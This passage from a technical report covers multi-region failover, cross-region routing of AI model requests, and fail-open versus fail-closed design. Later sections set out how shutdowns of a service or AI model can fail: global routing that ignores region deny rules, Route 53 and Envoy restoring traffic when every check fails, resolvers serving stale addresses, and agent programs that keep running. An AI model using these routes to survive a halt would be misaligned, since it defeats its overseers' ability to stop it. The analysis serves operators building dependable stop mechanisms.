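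Veeraraghavan and colleagues warn that moving traffic without enough spare capacity can overwhelm healthy data centers and cause cascading failures. Facebook limits the risk by moving traffic in steps and checking the health of the other data centers after each one. Emptying a data center of web traffic therefore takes ten minutes, although changing the setting takes less than one. The pauses also give caches in the other data centers time to fill, so fewer requests reach the databases behind them. If systems still run short of capacity, some simplify their work, for example by ranking posts with a method that needs less computation.

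Another reason to keep the first step small is that if a malformed or malicious request crashed the servers in A, rerouting it to B would crash B too.

An operator can't pace the traffic shift this way when the power is cut suddenly. DNS caches spread the shift over at least one TTL, which gives B and C a little time to adjust, but anycast can deliver most of A's traffic to them within seconds.

### Planned tests at Facebook and Dropbox

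Facebook tested its spare capacity in 2014 by shutting down an entire data center for a day. The facility used tens of megawatts, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014).

By 2018 Facebook was running several smaller tests a week, in which Maelstrom moved real traffic out of a data center as if it were failing. The company ran them at different times of day, including the busiest hours, and expected users to notice nothing. The first tests, which covered only the web servers, took more than ten hours and caused several problems, mostly because engineers didn't know which systems depended on which others.

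The order in which services move matters because if a backend service moves before the web traffic that uses it, the web servers have to contact a distant data center for every page. In one test, staff brought web traffic back while a service it needed was still switched off. Errors rose with the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service. The plan for moving all user traffic out of one data center had 79 tasks with 109 dependencies between them.

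Once those dependencies are recorded, Maelstrom can run unrelated tasks at the same time. In a real disaster, it moved the main web traffic in 10 minutes, all user-facing traffic in 40 and everything, including internal systems, in 110. Moving all user-facing traffic would have taken over four hours if the tasks had run one after another.

Bringing a data center back can be riskier than emptying it. After one network failure, a storage system tried to catch up on missed changes at more than ten times its usual rate. This traffic filled the network between data centers and delayed other services' replies to users.

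In most of these cases, the data center still partly works. In one incident, cut fiber cables removed more than 85% of a data center's network capacity. Facebook moved most user traffic out in about 17 minutes and used the remaining capacity to keep copying data in, so that the data center would be nearly up to date when it returned. A region that has lost all power cannot receive that data. Facebook's quarterly "storm tests" come closer to that case because they also stop the copying of data and block the tested data center's network connections.

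Dropbox went further and unplugged the cables. Much of its service ran in San Jose, close to the San Andreas Fault. Dropbox could already serve file contents from several regions at once, but it served metadata from one region at a time and needed a planned failover to switch regions. In May 2020, the script for one of these failovers failed halfway through and caused 47 minutes of downtime. Dropbox then created a dedicated team, rebuilt the failover software on Maelstrom's model and practiced monthly. Downtime per failover fell from 8–9 minutes at the start of 2021 to 4–5 minutes later that year.

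The team first tried the physical test in Dallas, where Dropbox had two facilities and few critical services. They unplugged one facility and planned to wait 30 minutes, but availability began to drop worldwide and they gave up after about four minutes. The unplugged facility contained proxies that servers in the other facility needed to reach storage at AWS. Those servers kept sending requests to the unplugged proxies, so losing one facility did more damage than losing both would have done. A few weeks later the team moved traffic away from the local services, then unplugged both facilities and saw no effect on availability.

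On November 18, 2021, Dropbox staff unplugged all three San Jose facilities, one by one, and left them disconnected for 30 minutes. Dropbox stayed available worldwide, although some internal services had unexpected trouble.

The test showed that Dropbox could run without San Jose, but not that it could survive losing San Jose without warning, because the team had already moved the metadata service and redirected the remaining traffic. Hardson-Hurley and colleagues expected that after a real disaster, Dropbox could be operating normally "within a matter of hours".

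Internal tools are easy to overlook in these plans, although engineers need them most during an outage. Grafana Labs' *How Dropbox rebuilt its logging stack with Grafana Loki* describes how a data center outage convinced Dropbox that its system for collecting server logs also had to run in several regions.

Facebook and Dropbox ran their own data centers and had engineers who worked on disaster recovery for years. Their results are closer to the best a well-prepared company can do than to what a typical cloud customer should expect.

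### The Gulf regions in 2026

AWS customers in the Gulf had no such preparation time in March 2026. Fortune reported that drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

AWS at first advised customers to use other zones in the same region. Red Hat repeated this advice for the UAE in the early afternoon of March 2 on *AWS Outage* (2026), a status page for customers whose software clusters it manages on AWS. About four hours later, Red Hat told the same customers to restore their backups in another region, ideally in Europe.

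Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves AWS's status messages from those days. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third was running normally, but some services there had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. A service spread over all three zones to survive the loss of one had lost two. By the formula above, the remaining zone could carry the full load only if each zone had been running at 33% or less.

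AWS then recommended that customers in both countries carry out their disaster recovery plans, restore backups stored in other regions and change their applications to send traffic elsewhere. AWS could not do this for them, because customers decide where their copies are stored and where their domain names point. On March 2, Route 53 was also slow to deliver DNS changes to its sites in Bahrain, so some users there may have kept getting old addresses after an operator had changed them.

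AWS suggested regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Bahrain would have been a poor choice for a company leaving the UAE. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. A war may disable multiple regions that a single power failure would not.

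The outage lasted for months. AWS said in a later update, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, although some were still working. Markovic reports that in September AWS gave up on data stored only in Bahrain or in the worst-hit UAE zone, and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### Who moved and who could not

In September, AWS said in a statement quoted by Haranas that most affected customers had got their services running elsewhere "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible". Amazon had said earlier that a large number of Bahrain customers were already operating from other parts of the world. Neither statement gives a figure or the time the moves took.

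Some individual cases suggest that recovery can take hours or days. Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery company based in Dubai, went down and resumed service after moving overnight, according to a daily.dev summary of an Ars Technica article. EnterpriseAM's website, which ran from AWS in the UAE, was down for more than a day before it switched to a backup, according to its article *Dubai's data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem*.

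Banks had a harder time. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were unavailable on March 2, and the bank directed customers with urgent transactions to its branches, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay also reported disruption.

Data residency rules require some organizations, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, to keep their data inside the country. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, Christian (2026) argues that these customers could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to wait. AWS has only one region in the UAE, so customers who had to keep their data there could not keep a second copy in another AWS region.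 A copy with another provider in the UAE would have met the requirement but been exposed to the same attacks.

Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), published nine days after the first strike, reported that the UAE's central bank had relaxed the rule by issuing short-term permits for banks to move some data to foreign data centers. Other Gulf countries had not done the same. A permit helps only if the data is still accessible or a copy exists, so it could not help customers whose only copy was in a destroyed zone.

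Governments may have been exposed too. Prewar AWS material cited by DefenseScoop suggests that Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to the AWS region there. It isn't clear how much of that data was also stored elsewhere.

### Automatic escape is probably the exception

The Gulf outage is the best available evidence on how many services can move out of a dark region without human help, and it suggests that most of those hosted there could not. AWS says most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying data out of a damaged region, which a service already running in several regions with current data would not need to do.

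This evidence is biased, because a company whose service moved automatically had no outage to announce and would rarely appear in the news. Customers who chose a Gulf region may also differ from AWS customers in general. Many serve local users, and some had to keep their data in the country. A worldwide service has more reason to run in several regions already, since this also puts its servers closer to its users. AWS's statements don't separate customers who failed over automatically from those who rebuilt by hand, so they don't show the percentage in each group.

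Even large services can often move only part of their work out of a failed region. Veeraraghavan and colleagues observed in 2018 that most internet services combine systems that can run anywhere with others that run in one place or need a failover. Dropbox tried for years to serve its metadata from several regions at once, but the work had stalled by 2017. When a service like these loses a region, its web pages may still load while logins or payments stop working.

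More services will probably be able to fail over to another region in future. Christian writes that the strikes have pushed many customers to give up single-region set-ups and accept the cost of running in several regions.

Switching off the regions where a service currently runs may therefore stop it only briefly. If example.com runs in a single region, switching that region off would stop it at once, without any change to DNS, routes or proxies. But if a usable backup exists elsewhere, the operator could have the service running again by the next morning, as Careem did.

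## How requests to AI models move between regions

Careem took a night to move its service out of the Gulf, but a request to an AI model can move to another region in a fraction of a second. The big cloud platforms routinely send these requests between regions, even when nothing has failed. The chips that run large models are scarce, so a platform can serve more customers by using idle chips in any region.

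Suppose example.com adds a shopping assistant. The shop's backend sends each customer's question to a large language model and passes the answer back. The cloud provider runs the model in regions A, B and C. Customers still reach the shop through DNS, anycast or a load balancer, but the backend's request to the model is separate, and the platform picks the region for it.

### Who picks the region

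On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, the customer chooses an inference profile, which combines a model with a list of regions that may run it. AWS calls the region where a request enters the source region, and the regions that may process it destination regions (*Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*). Bedrock picks the destination for each request. AWS lists user traffic, demand and resource use as the factors in that choice, but doesn't give a formula (*Geographic cross-Region inference*).

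Google's customers choose where their requests can be processed by the address they send them to. The global endpoint sends each request to any region with free capacity for the model (Yao and Pareek, 2025, *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI*). In April 2026 Google added endpoints for Claude that do the same within the United States or the European Union (Lyall and Li, 2026, *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*). On Microsoft's Foundry platform, customers choose when they set up a model, by picking a global, data zone or regional deployment.

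| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest option | All commercial AWS regions | Any region with capacity for the model | Any Azure region |
| Middle option | One geography, such as the US or EU | US or EU | One data zone, such as the US or EU |
| Where the request enters | The source region the customer names | An address that names no region (global endpoint) | The region of the customer's deployment |

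The widest option is often the cheapest. AWS charges about 10% less for global routing than for routing within one geography.

The lists of regions can change, so anyone who wants to know where a model could be running needs a current one. AWS never alters the list in a geographic profile, but it adds new regions to its global profiles as they open. Microsoft may add regions to its EU zone without notice. By May 2026 the zone covered nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland.

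Even when a customer names a single region, the request may be processed in another. In *Where your data lives and is processed*, Google Cloud promises only that a request to the Iowa endpoint stays within the United States. In September 2026, the consultancy Timewell quoted similar wording from Microsoft, which lets regional deployments process requests in other regions of the same geography for operational reasons.

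Whether customers can find out which region processed a request depends on the cloud provider. AWS records the region in the customer's logs, and warns that Bedrock can use regions the customer never enabled. Google Cloud tells users of its global endpoint that they can't control or know which region gets a request.

### When the entry region goes dark

Free capacity in B and C helps only if the request reaches the platform. Microsoft warns that with a global or data zone deployment, an interruption in the primary region affects all traffic that goes there first. The company therefore recommends a second deployment in another region and a gateway that switches between the two. Both deployments draw on the same pool of chips, so the second adds no capacity. Microsoft says it only protects against losing the first deployment's endpoint.

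Bedrock probably has the same weakness, because the customer's program contacts a named source region. If example.com sends all its model requests to A and A goes dark, Bedrock never receives the requests and so can't forward them. The operator or automatic software has to change the source region to B. Google's global endpoint avoids this step because its address doesn't name a region.

In January 2026 a customer wrote on Microsoft's support forum that an outage of OpenAI models in the Sweden Central region had stopped a production service, and asked when the model would be back there (More Rupesh, 2026). The service stopped even though the model was available in other regions. The post doesn't give the deployment type, so it is unclear whether global routing failed or the customer had never used it.

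### Why model requests travel well

A language model normally remembers nothing between requests. When a customer sends the shopping assistant a tenth message, the shop's backend sends the first nine messages and their answers along with it. Any region with a copy of the model can therefore continue the conversation. (Some services store the conversation on the server instead, and then the new region needs that data too.)

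Distance also matters less for model requests than for web pages. A web server often needs only tens of milliseconds to produce a page. The trip to another region can add up to 200 milliseconds. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) notes that model requests often take seconds or tens of seconds, so the same trip is a small part of the total.

If A loses power while the model is writing an answer, the rest of that answer is lost. The shop can resend the whole conversation to B. B may word its answer differently, but repeating the request does no harm if the model only produces text. If the model had already placed an order through a tool, repeating the request is as risky as repeating a payment.

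### What a long conversation loses

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes all the input, in a phase called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time. During prefill it computes intermediate results for every token and stores them in the KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored results and process only the new part.

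These results usually stay in the cluster that computed them. *CacheRoute* (2026), a paper on routing requests by their stored text, describes how a request loses the benefit of these results when it spills over from a full server to another. The same happens when a conversation moves from region A to region B.

Suppose a customer has uploaded several long manuals and the next request contains 100,000 tokens, of which A has already stored 90,000. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, use the same proportions to show that caching leaves only 10,000 tokens to process. Ling, Fang and Qian (2026), in *KVCompass*, give about 0.1 milliseconds per token as a typical prefill speed and about 100 milliseconds as a typical one-way delay between distant regions. Without any queue, the wait for the first word of the answer is then:

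| Request goes to | Tokens to process | Prefill | Extra network delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the stored results | 10,000 | 1 s | none | 1 s |
| B, without them | 100,000 | 10 s | 0.2 s | 10.2 s |
| B, for the next message with 10,000 new tokens | 10,000 | 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.2 s |

The customer waits about nine seconds longer for the first message and 0.2 seconds longer for each message after that. The first delay may actually be longer, because the work per token grows with the length of the text.

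By the same figures, a round trip of 0.2 seconds takes as long as processing 2,000 tokens. If B has cached more than 2,000 tokens of a request's text and A has cached none, sending the request to B is faster than starting again in A. Ling and colleagues put the threshold between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens, depending on the distance.

Google's endpoints for Claude first try the region that holds the stored prompt, then use the next available one if that region is full. AWS warns that cross-region routing may lead to more cache writes when demand is high, meaning more regions process the same text again.

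The surviving regions bear this loss on top of the extra traffic. Suppose A, B and C have equal traffic and every request looks like the one above. When A fails, B receives half of A's requests, and each of them needs ten times the usual prefill. B's prefill work rises to 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 times its normal level, although it receives only 1.5 times as many requests. The tenfold prefill lasts until each conversation has had one turn in its new region.

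This is more realistic for some services than others. Toniolo and colleagues built a dataset from a week of production records in which requests averaged about 18,000 tokens and repeated almost 90% of their text from earlier requests. At that rate, the factor of six is about right if A had stored all the repeated text. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they found that only 32.5% of the text was repeated. Most of that was shared between users, so B may already have it stored. The missing cache would make little difference to a region that takes over ordinary short chats.

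### Research on balancing model requests across regions

Xia and colleagues built SkyLB to let regions share their chips. Each region has its own load balancer, which sends requests to local servers while any of them has room. Otherwise, it forwards them to another region with room, preferably the one most likely to have the start of the text stored. The researchers tested SkyLB on up to 12 servers in the United States, Europe and Asia, each running a model with 8 billion parameters on one small GPU.

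SkyLB handled 1.12 to 2.06 times as much work as most of the systems it was compared with. The largest gains were over a general-purpose Google gateway that doesn't consider stored text. On one set of math problems, a much simpler rule that sent related requests to the same server was 2% faster than SkyLB.

Demand peaks at different hours around the world, so nine shared servers did the work of 12 that each served only their own region, which cut costs by 25%. This result matters more for a dark region, because an operator who makes that saving gives up idle servers that could have taken over the region's load. Xia and colleagues didn't test the loss of a region.

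For each possible server, GORGO adds the network delay, the queueing time and the time needed to prefill text that isn't stored there. It sends the request to the server with the lowest total, and adjusts the weights of the network and queue terms based on real traffic. Toniolo and colleagues ran a proxy in Ashburn, Virginia, with model servers in Ashburn, Frankfurt and Seoul. In two half-hour tests, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token was 6.9% and 15.5% shorter than under a rule that kept each session on one server. The 95th-percentile time for a whole answer was 14.3% and 30.9% shorter.

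GORGO did worse in a separate test at full load, which is closer to what B and C would face after a failure. By the same measure, the wait for the first token was 8.3 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds under the simple rule, although whole answers still arrived somewhat sooner with GORGO. Toniolo and colleagues advise operators to find a level of traffic that doesn't overload the servers before running GORGO.

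KVCompass, by Ling and colleagues, goes further by letting every region find text stored anywhere in the world. Each region keeps a compact index of which servers hold which text, so it can look text up without contacting another continent. In WildChat, about 17% of the possible reuse of shared text crossed a regional boundary. The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 64 servers and on 14 real servers on three continents. The 99th-percentile wait for the first token was 1.3 to 14 times shorter than with other methods. If region A goes dark, though, the index can't recover results that only A had stored.

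*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes another approach, in which one data center processes a long input, a step called prefill, and sends the intermediate results to another, which writes the answer. The results take up a lot of bandwidth, so the system does this only when the faster prefill justifies the transfer.

All of these systems make it easier for a service to keep running when it loses a region, but SkyLB could also complicate a shutdown. If the load balancer in region A fails, a central controller assigns region A's model servers to the nearest load balancer in another region. If an operator switched off only region A's load balancer, the chips in region A would therefore keep answering requests that arrive through the other region.

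### Training runs and agents stay where they are

Load balancers can't move a training run because it is a job already in progress. Its chips constantly exchange results and read from a large store of data nearby. Google Cloud requires a training job that uses one of its managed datasets to run in the dataset's region, according to *Locations for machine learning services*.

An AI agent consists of a model and a program that calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model chooses, and returns the results to it. The program itself starts any connections it needs, such as those to read websites, send email or rent servers, so it can keep working when nobody can reach it from outside. Deleting its DNS name or withdrawing its address from anycast might not stop it.

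The agent's program also runs in a particular place, even if its model requests go all over the world. Google Cloud has customers place the agent's runtime, sessions and memory in named locations. Microsoft's Foundry has no automatic failover, and Microsoft tells customers to resubmit jobs that were running when a region failed. Customers can prepare a second region to shorten recovery. Microsoft estimates that recovery takes minutes if both regions are fully active, 30 minutes to two hours if the second has its critical parts ready, and two to eight hours if staff still have to deploy the models there.

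A customer can submit a batch job to Microsoft as a file of many model requests. The platform can process these in any Azure region and aims to finish within 24 hours. Blocking new requests from users probably doesn't stop the platform from processing a file that has already been submitted.

### Shutting a region or refusing the model

The effect of a shutdown depends on these differences. Suppose somebody either cuts the power in region A or makes the platform refuse every request for the model at the gateway where it checks permissions.

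| What is running | Power cut in A | Model refused at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from users | Continue in B or C, with some delay, if they can enter there | Stop in every region |
| Training run in A | Stops until restarted elsewhere | Continues |
| Agent program in A that calls the model through the gateway | Stops | Keeps running, but gets no new decisions from the model |
| Agent program outside A that calls the model through the gateway | Continues, using B or C | Keeps running, but gets no new decisions from the model |
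| Agent in A with its own copy of the model | Stops | Continues |

An agent program that loses access to its model is much less capable, but it may still finish actions it has already started. Stopping the agent completely also requires ending the program.

A Bedrock customer blocks a model by changing permissions. Global routing requires three: one for the profile, one for the model in the source region, and one for the model with no region specified. Removing any one of them blocks global routing, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. An explicit deny rule is safer because it still applies if somebody later restores the permissions. Neither method depends on a TTL or on users' devices, though an answer already in progress may still finish.

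A rule that forbids region B by name doesn't prevent global routing from sending a request there. Bedrock checks permissions for global routing against a region called "unspecified", so the rule doesn't match. A rule that permits only certain named regions does block global routing, unless the list includes "unspecified".

With geographic profiles, however, a request fails instead of going to another region if Bedrock tries to send it to a destination region that the customer's rules block. Blocking a region can therefore cause more disruption than an outage there.

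AWS's example of a rule against global routing also leaves other routes open. Users can still call the same model through a geographic profile or in a single region, so an operator who wants to stop all use of the model has to deny every way of calling it. A customer's rule covers only that customer's accounts, so AWS would have to disable the model to stop it for everyone on Bedrock.

Even that would cover only one cloud. AWS and Google both offer Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, and a refusal at AWS doesn't affect requests to Google. Google also offers models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Requests to a private copy don't pass through any cloud platform's gateway, so stopping the copy means finding the machines it runs on.

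## Failing open and failing closed

Before a gateway can refuse a request for a model, it has to look up the caller's permissions. If the lookup fails, the gateway either lets the request through or rejects it, and its designers have to choose which in advance.

Google's handbook on security and reliability defines the two options using the example of a system whose access rules don't load. A system that fails open keeps serving when it cannot determine whether it should, so it admits everyone, while one that fails closed stops serving and admits nobody. Failing open favors reliability and failing closed favors security, and the handbook calls the two principles "clearly at odds".

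### Open, closed, reliable and safe

Reliability is how rarely a system fails, while "open" and "closed" describe only what it does after a failure. A fail-closed gateway that loses its permissions for a minute a year is therefore more reliable than a fail-open one that crashes every week.

"Safe" is a less useful word here because engineers use it for both behaviors. Google's handbook pairs it with failing open. Security engineers have mostly used it to mean failing closed since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published a set of design principles that included "fail-safe defaults", under which a system denies access unless somebody has granted it. MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses lists "failing open" as another name for one of them. The US government's NIST glossary defines "fail safe" in terms of harm instead. A system fails safe if it ends its functions in a way that prevents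 damage to specified data, property or lives, even if the failure lets an intruder in.

Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access is harmless only when a system does nothing but provide information. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's connection to the internet. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down, leaving residents in the cold for a week.

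Systems that steer traffic must fail either open or closed when every region looks unhealthy, or when they can no longer check the regions' health. Zenlayer's *Health Check*, the documentation for a cloud load balancer, gives two explanations for when every backend fails its check. Either all the backends are down, or the check itself has broken, perhaps because somebody changed a firewall rule. Zenlayer's load balancer fails closed by default and returns errors, but it can be set to treat every backend as healthy instead. Several more widely used systems fail open by default.

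### Route 53's mode of last resort

When every record for a name is unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy. AWS calls this the mode of last resort. It reasons that a badly configured health check can fail while the application still works, and that after a cascading overload, spreading users over all the regions again is better than returning no address.

Suppose the operator of example.com tries to halt the shop by making the health page in each region return an error, while the shop keeps running. The weights for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1, so Route 53 normally gives A half of all DNS answers and B and C a quarter each. The operator fails A's check first, and B and C get half each. When B fails as well, C gets everything. When C fails too, Route 53 goes back to the original split, and customers can reach the shop as before.

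If the operator has cut the power in A and B but only made the health check fail in C, three quarters of new lookups lead to dark regions and the other quarter still reach a working shop in C.

AWS built the same behavior into a load balancer that works inside one region. According to AWS's *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups*, if no server in a zone is healthy, AWS removes that zone's address from DNS. But if all servers in all zones are unhealthy at the same time, the load balancer allows traffic to every one of them. If an operator makes the servers fail their health checks one zone at a time, traffic shrinks as intended until the last server fails, and then it returns to all of them.

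### Envoy's panic threshold

Envoy, an open-source proxy, can start to ignore health checks while some servers still pass them. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that when fewer than 50% of the servers in a group are healthy, Envoy by default sends requests to all of them to prevent a cascading overload.

If there is a standby group, Envoy moves traffic there first. Its published examples fit the rule that a group can take a percentage of the traffic equal to 1.4 times the percentage of its hosts that are healthy, up to 100%. The panic threshold applies only when the groups together can't take all the traffic.

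Suppose Envoy sends example.com's requests to ten servers in A and keeps ten in B on standby. An operator fails the health checks in A and then in B. By Envoy's rules, the traffic divides like this:

| Servers passing in A | Servers passing in B | Requests to A | Requests to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

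Region A gets no requests until the sixth server in region B fails. Both regions are then below the threshold, so Envoy splits requests between them according to how many servers each has, healthy or not. Half the requests go back to A, where no server has passed a health check for some time.

Operators have run into this by accident. *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks* (Lazovskiy, 2023) describes a database with one main server and several standbys. Envoy kept the standbys in use after they failed their health checks, even when Lazovskiy stopped the database program on one of them. Another user suggested that panic routing was the cause, since fewer than half of the servers were healthy, and recommended setting the panic threshold to zero.

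With a threshold of zero, Envoy uses only healthy servers and returns a 503 error when none are left. Operators can also keep the threshold above zero and have Envoy reject all requests once the share of healthy servers falls below it, even though some servers could still respond. Envoy's documentation recommends this for services that tend to fail completely or not at all, because it takes load off the servers before they have all failed.

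### Resolvers that return expired answers

A resolver needs a rule for what to do when a stored answer has expired and the authoritative name servers don't reply. Engineers had generally read the older standards as requiring the resolver to discard the answer. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, 2020), an IETF standard also known as RFC 8767, allows resolvers to keep using the expired answer. The rationale is that attacks and network faults can stop name servers from replying, while the addresses they would have returned usually haven't changed.

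Suppose a user looks up example.com just after the TTL has run out. The resolver queries the name servers, and if it has no result after 1.8 seconds, it returns the expired address, because many devices give up after two seconds. It gives that address a new TTL of 30 seconds and keeps trying in the background. If the name servers still don't respond, it retries them at most once every 30 seconds. The standard suggests keeping expired answers for one to three days.

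If an operator tries to halt example.com by switching off its name servers, and the TTL is 60 seconds, users of an ordinary resolver lose the address within a minute, but users of a resolver that follows RFC 8767 may be able to reach A, B and C for another three days.

Making the name servers return errors doesn't help, because the resolver treats most error codes as if the servers hadn't replied. During the IETF's discussions, somebody suggested that resolvers should treat "Refused" from every name server for a domain as an instruction to remove the name. Lawrence and colleagues leave that choice to software makers, because misconfigured servers return "Refused" too. But a resolver must accept NXDOMAIN, the authoritative message that a name doesn't exist. So an operator who wants to stop the service through DNS should keep the name servers running and have them return NXDOMAIN.

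The standard also makes it harder to check whether a halt has worked, because it doesn't require resolvers to mark expired answers. Marking them was considered but rejected as too much trouble for too little value. If a resolver returns A's address an hour after the shutdown, the operator can't tell from the answer alone whether a name server is still giving it out.

Akamai, a large CDN, has used this method since 2011, and common resolver programs such as BIND and Unbound offer it as an option. Lawrence and colleagues give no figure for the share of users whose resolvers have it switched on.

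### The Facebook outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook's name servers failed closed. Each name server site checked whether it could reach the company's data centers, and withdrew its own BGP routes if it couldn't. This rule works well when one site loses contact, but on October 4, 2021, every site lost contact at once and they all withdrew their routes.

Data Centre Review's *Facebook outage* (2021) quotes the company's explanation that, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity took down every connection in the backbone, the private network between the data centers. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The name servers were still running when they withdrew their routes.

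Medina (2021), in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, and Martinho and Strickx recorded the outage from outside:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:39 | Facebook withdraws hundreds of prefixes and restores most of them almost at once, but not those of its name servers |
| 15:50 | Cloudflare's public resolver can no longer find facebook.com |
| 21:00 | Facebook's network starts to send new routing updates |
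| 21:20 | Cloudflare's resolver finds facebook.com again |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook |

The name was missing for about five and a half hours, and the whole disruption lasted about seven.

Engineers couldn't undo the command remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools for diagnosing faults had also stopped working because they depended on the company's DNS. Facebook sent staff to the data centers, but strict security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

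Moving the names to an outside DNS company wouldn't have been quick either. Medina notes that resolvers could store the list of Facebook's name servers for two days, so some users' resolvers would have kept trying the old ones. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* criticizes Facebook for having all its name servers in one network and for using short TTLs, which had also hurt Dyn's customers in 2016.

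Once the backbone was working again, Facebook had to restore traffic gradually. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches. The company's earlier storm tests helped, although none had simulated losing the whole backbone.

Critics blamed the design more than the mistake. In Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, the security researcher Fred Cohen called Facebook negligent for letting one action have such consequences. ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* highlights how a failed connection automatically led to the withdrawal of routes.

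The automatic withdrawal probably didn't cause most of the downtime, though. Medina found that one large provider had routes to 309 Facebook prefixes before the outage and 259 during it, and that nearly all the missing ones contained name servers. Ullrich (2021), in *Facebook Outage*, a quick analysis written that afternoon, instead attributed the failure to missing routes for Facebook's address space in general. The remaining routes were of little use because the backbone behind them was down. A covering prefix for two of the four name servers stayed up throughout, but Facebook's edge routers dropped the packets that followed it. Medina also saw connection errors just before DNS failed and again after it returned. If the name servers had failed open, most users would probably have received an address and then an error.

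Failing closed did make the outage worse in other ways. It may have cut the engineers off from their internal tools, and it disrupted other companies, because apps and users kept retrying. Martinho and Strickx report that resolvers worldwide received 30 times the usual number of queries.

The outage also gives a rough idea of how widely resolvers used expired answers in 2021. Facebook's name servers did not respond, which is the case RFC 8767 covers, but Cloudflare's and Google's public resolvers both returned errors for facebook.com. Google's did so even though Kumari and Sood, who co-wrote the RFC, worked there.

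### The case for failing open

Nolan (2022), in *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks*, warns that a faulty change to a health check can take down a working service. Health checks are good at finding the occasional broken server, but when most servers fail at once, acting on their results often makes things worse.

A rough calculation supports this. If each of example.com's three regions is down 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three are down together a billionth of the time. If a bad update breaks all three health pages for ten minutes every five years, they are broken together about four millionths of the time. When all three checks fail, a false alarm would therefore be about 3,800 times as likely as a real outage.

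Real failures are less independent than that. One faulty configuration took down Azure Front Door around the world, and a shared database can take down three regions together. Even then, failing open usually does little harm. If A, B and C really are down, a user who gets A's address sees an error, much as they would without any address.

This argument assumes that an unhealthy region does no harm by serving. That holds for most accidents, but not if an intruder controls the region or somebody has deliberately failed its checks because the service is causing harm. It can also fail in an accident. Facebook's *More Details on Today's Outage* (2010) describes a feedback loop that kept a group of databases overloaded. Engineers could break the loop only by stopping all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the site. They then let users back in slowly. So the people who keep a service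 running sometimes need a dependable way to stop it.

Nolan's advice for a major outage could undo a shutdown. She recommends having a procedure ready to switch off health checks quickly. An engineer who sees all three regions fail, and doesn't know that somebody ordered it, might follow that procedure and bring the service back. She also describes automation that replaces unhealthy servers with new ones. If an operator makes the checks fail by changing the health page on each server, the replacements may start with the original page and pass the checks.

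### The case for failing closed

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying access by default mainly because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system requires explicit permission, a mistake usually locks somebody out, and that person complains, but a mistake in a system that allows access unless somebody has forbidden it lets people in and may go unnoticed. A failed shutdown can also go unnoticed, because users who can still reach the shop have no reason to report it.

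Anyone who can fake the signal that a fail-closed system relies on can shut down the service. Google's handbook therefore favors having servers check their own condition, because an attacker might simulate an outside signal and force a whole fleet offline. It also advises against letting automation make very large changes unsupervised. Instead, automation gets a "change budget", and once that is used up, a person has to decide whether to allow more changes.

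Facebook might have kept some of its name servers online by allowing only a third of its sites to withdraw their routes automatically. But sites cut off from the backbone may not be able to count how many others have withdrawn. Exempting a few sites from automatic withdrawal would be simpler.

### Open to accidents and closed to orders

A service can combine the two designs if it treats an order to stop differently from a failure. Some of the systems described here already do:

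| System | Every check fails, or the source is silent | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Route 53 | Treats all records as healthy | Deleting the records |
| Envoy, default settings | Sends requests to all servers | Setting it to reject requests below the threshold |
| Cloudflare's load balancer | Sends requests to a fallback group | Disabling the fallback group as well |
| Resolver that follows RFC 8767 | Returns the expired address for one to three days | An authoritative NXDOMAIN |

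Cloudflare returns an error to users only if every group of servers is unhealthy and the operator has disabled the fallback group.

The order has to be a message that is unlikely to be sent by accident. Silence, failed checks and power cuts don't qualify, because they can all happen accidentally. NXDOMAIN isn't perfect either, since an operator can delete a name by mistake, but Lawrence and colleagues have resolvers accept it because "there is no effective way to distinguish operator intent" from an error.

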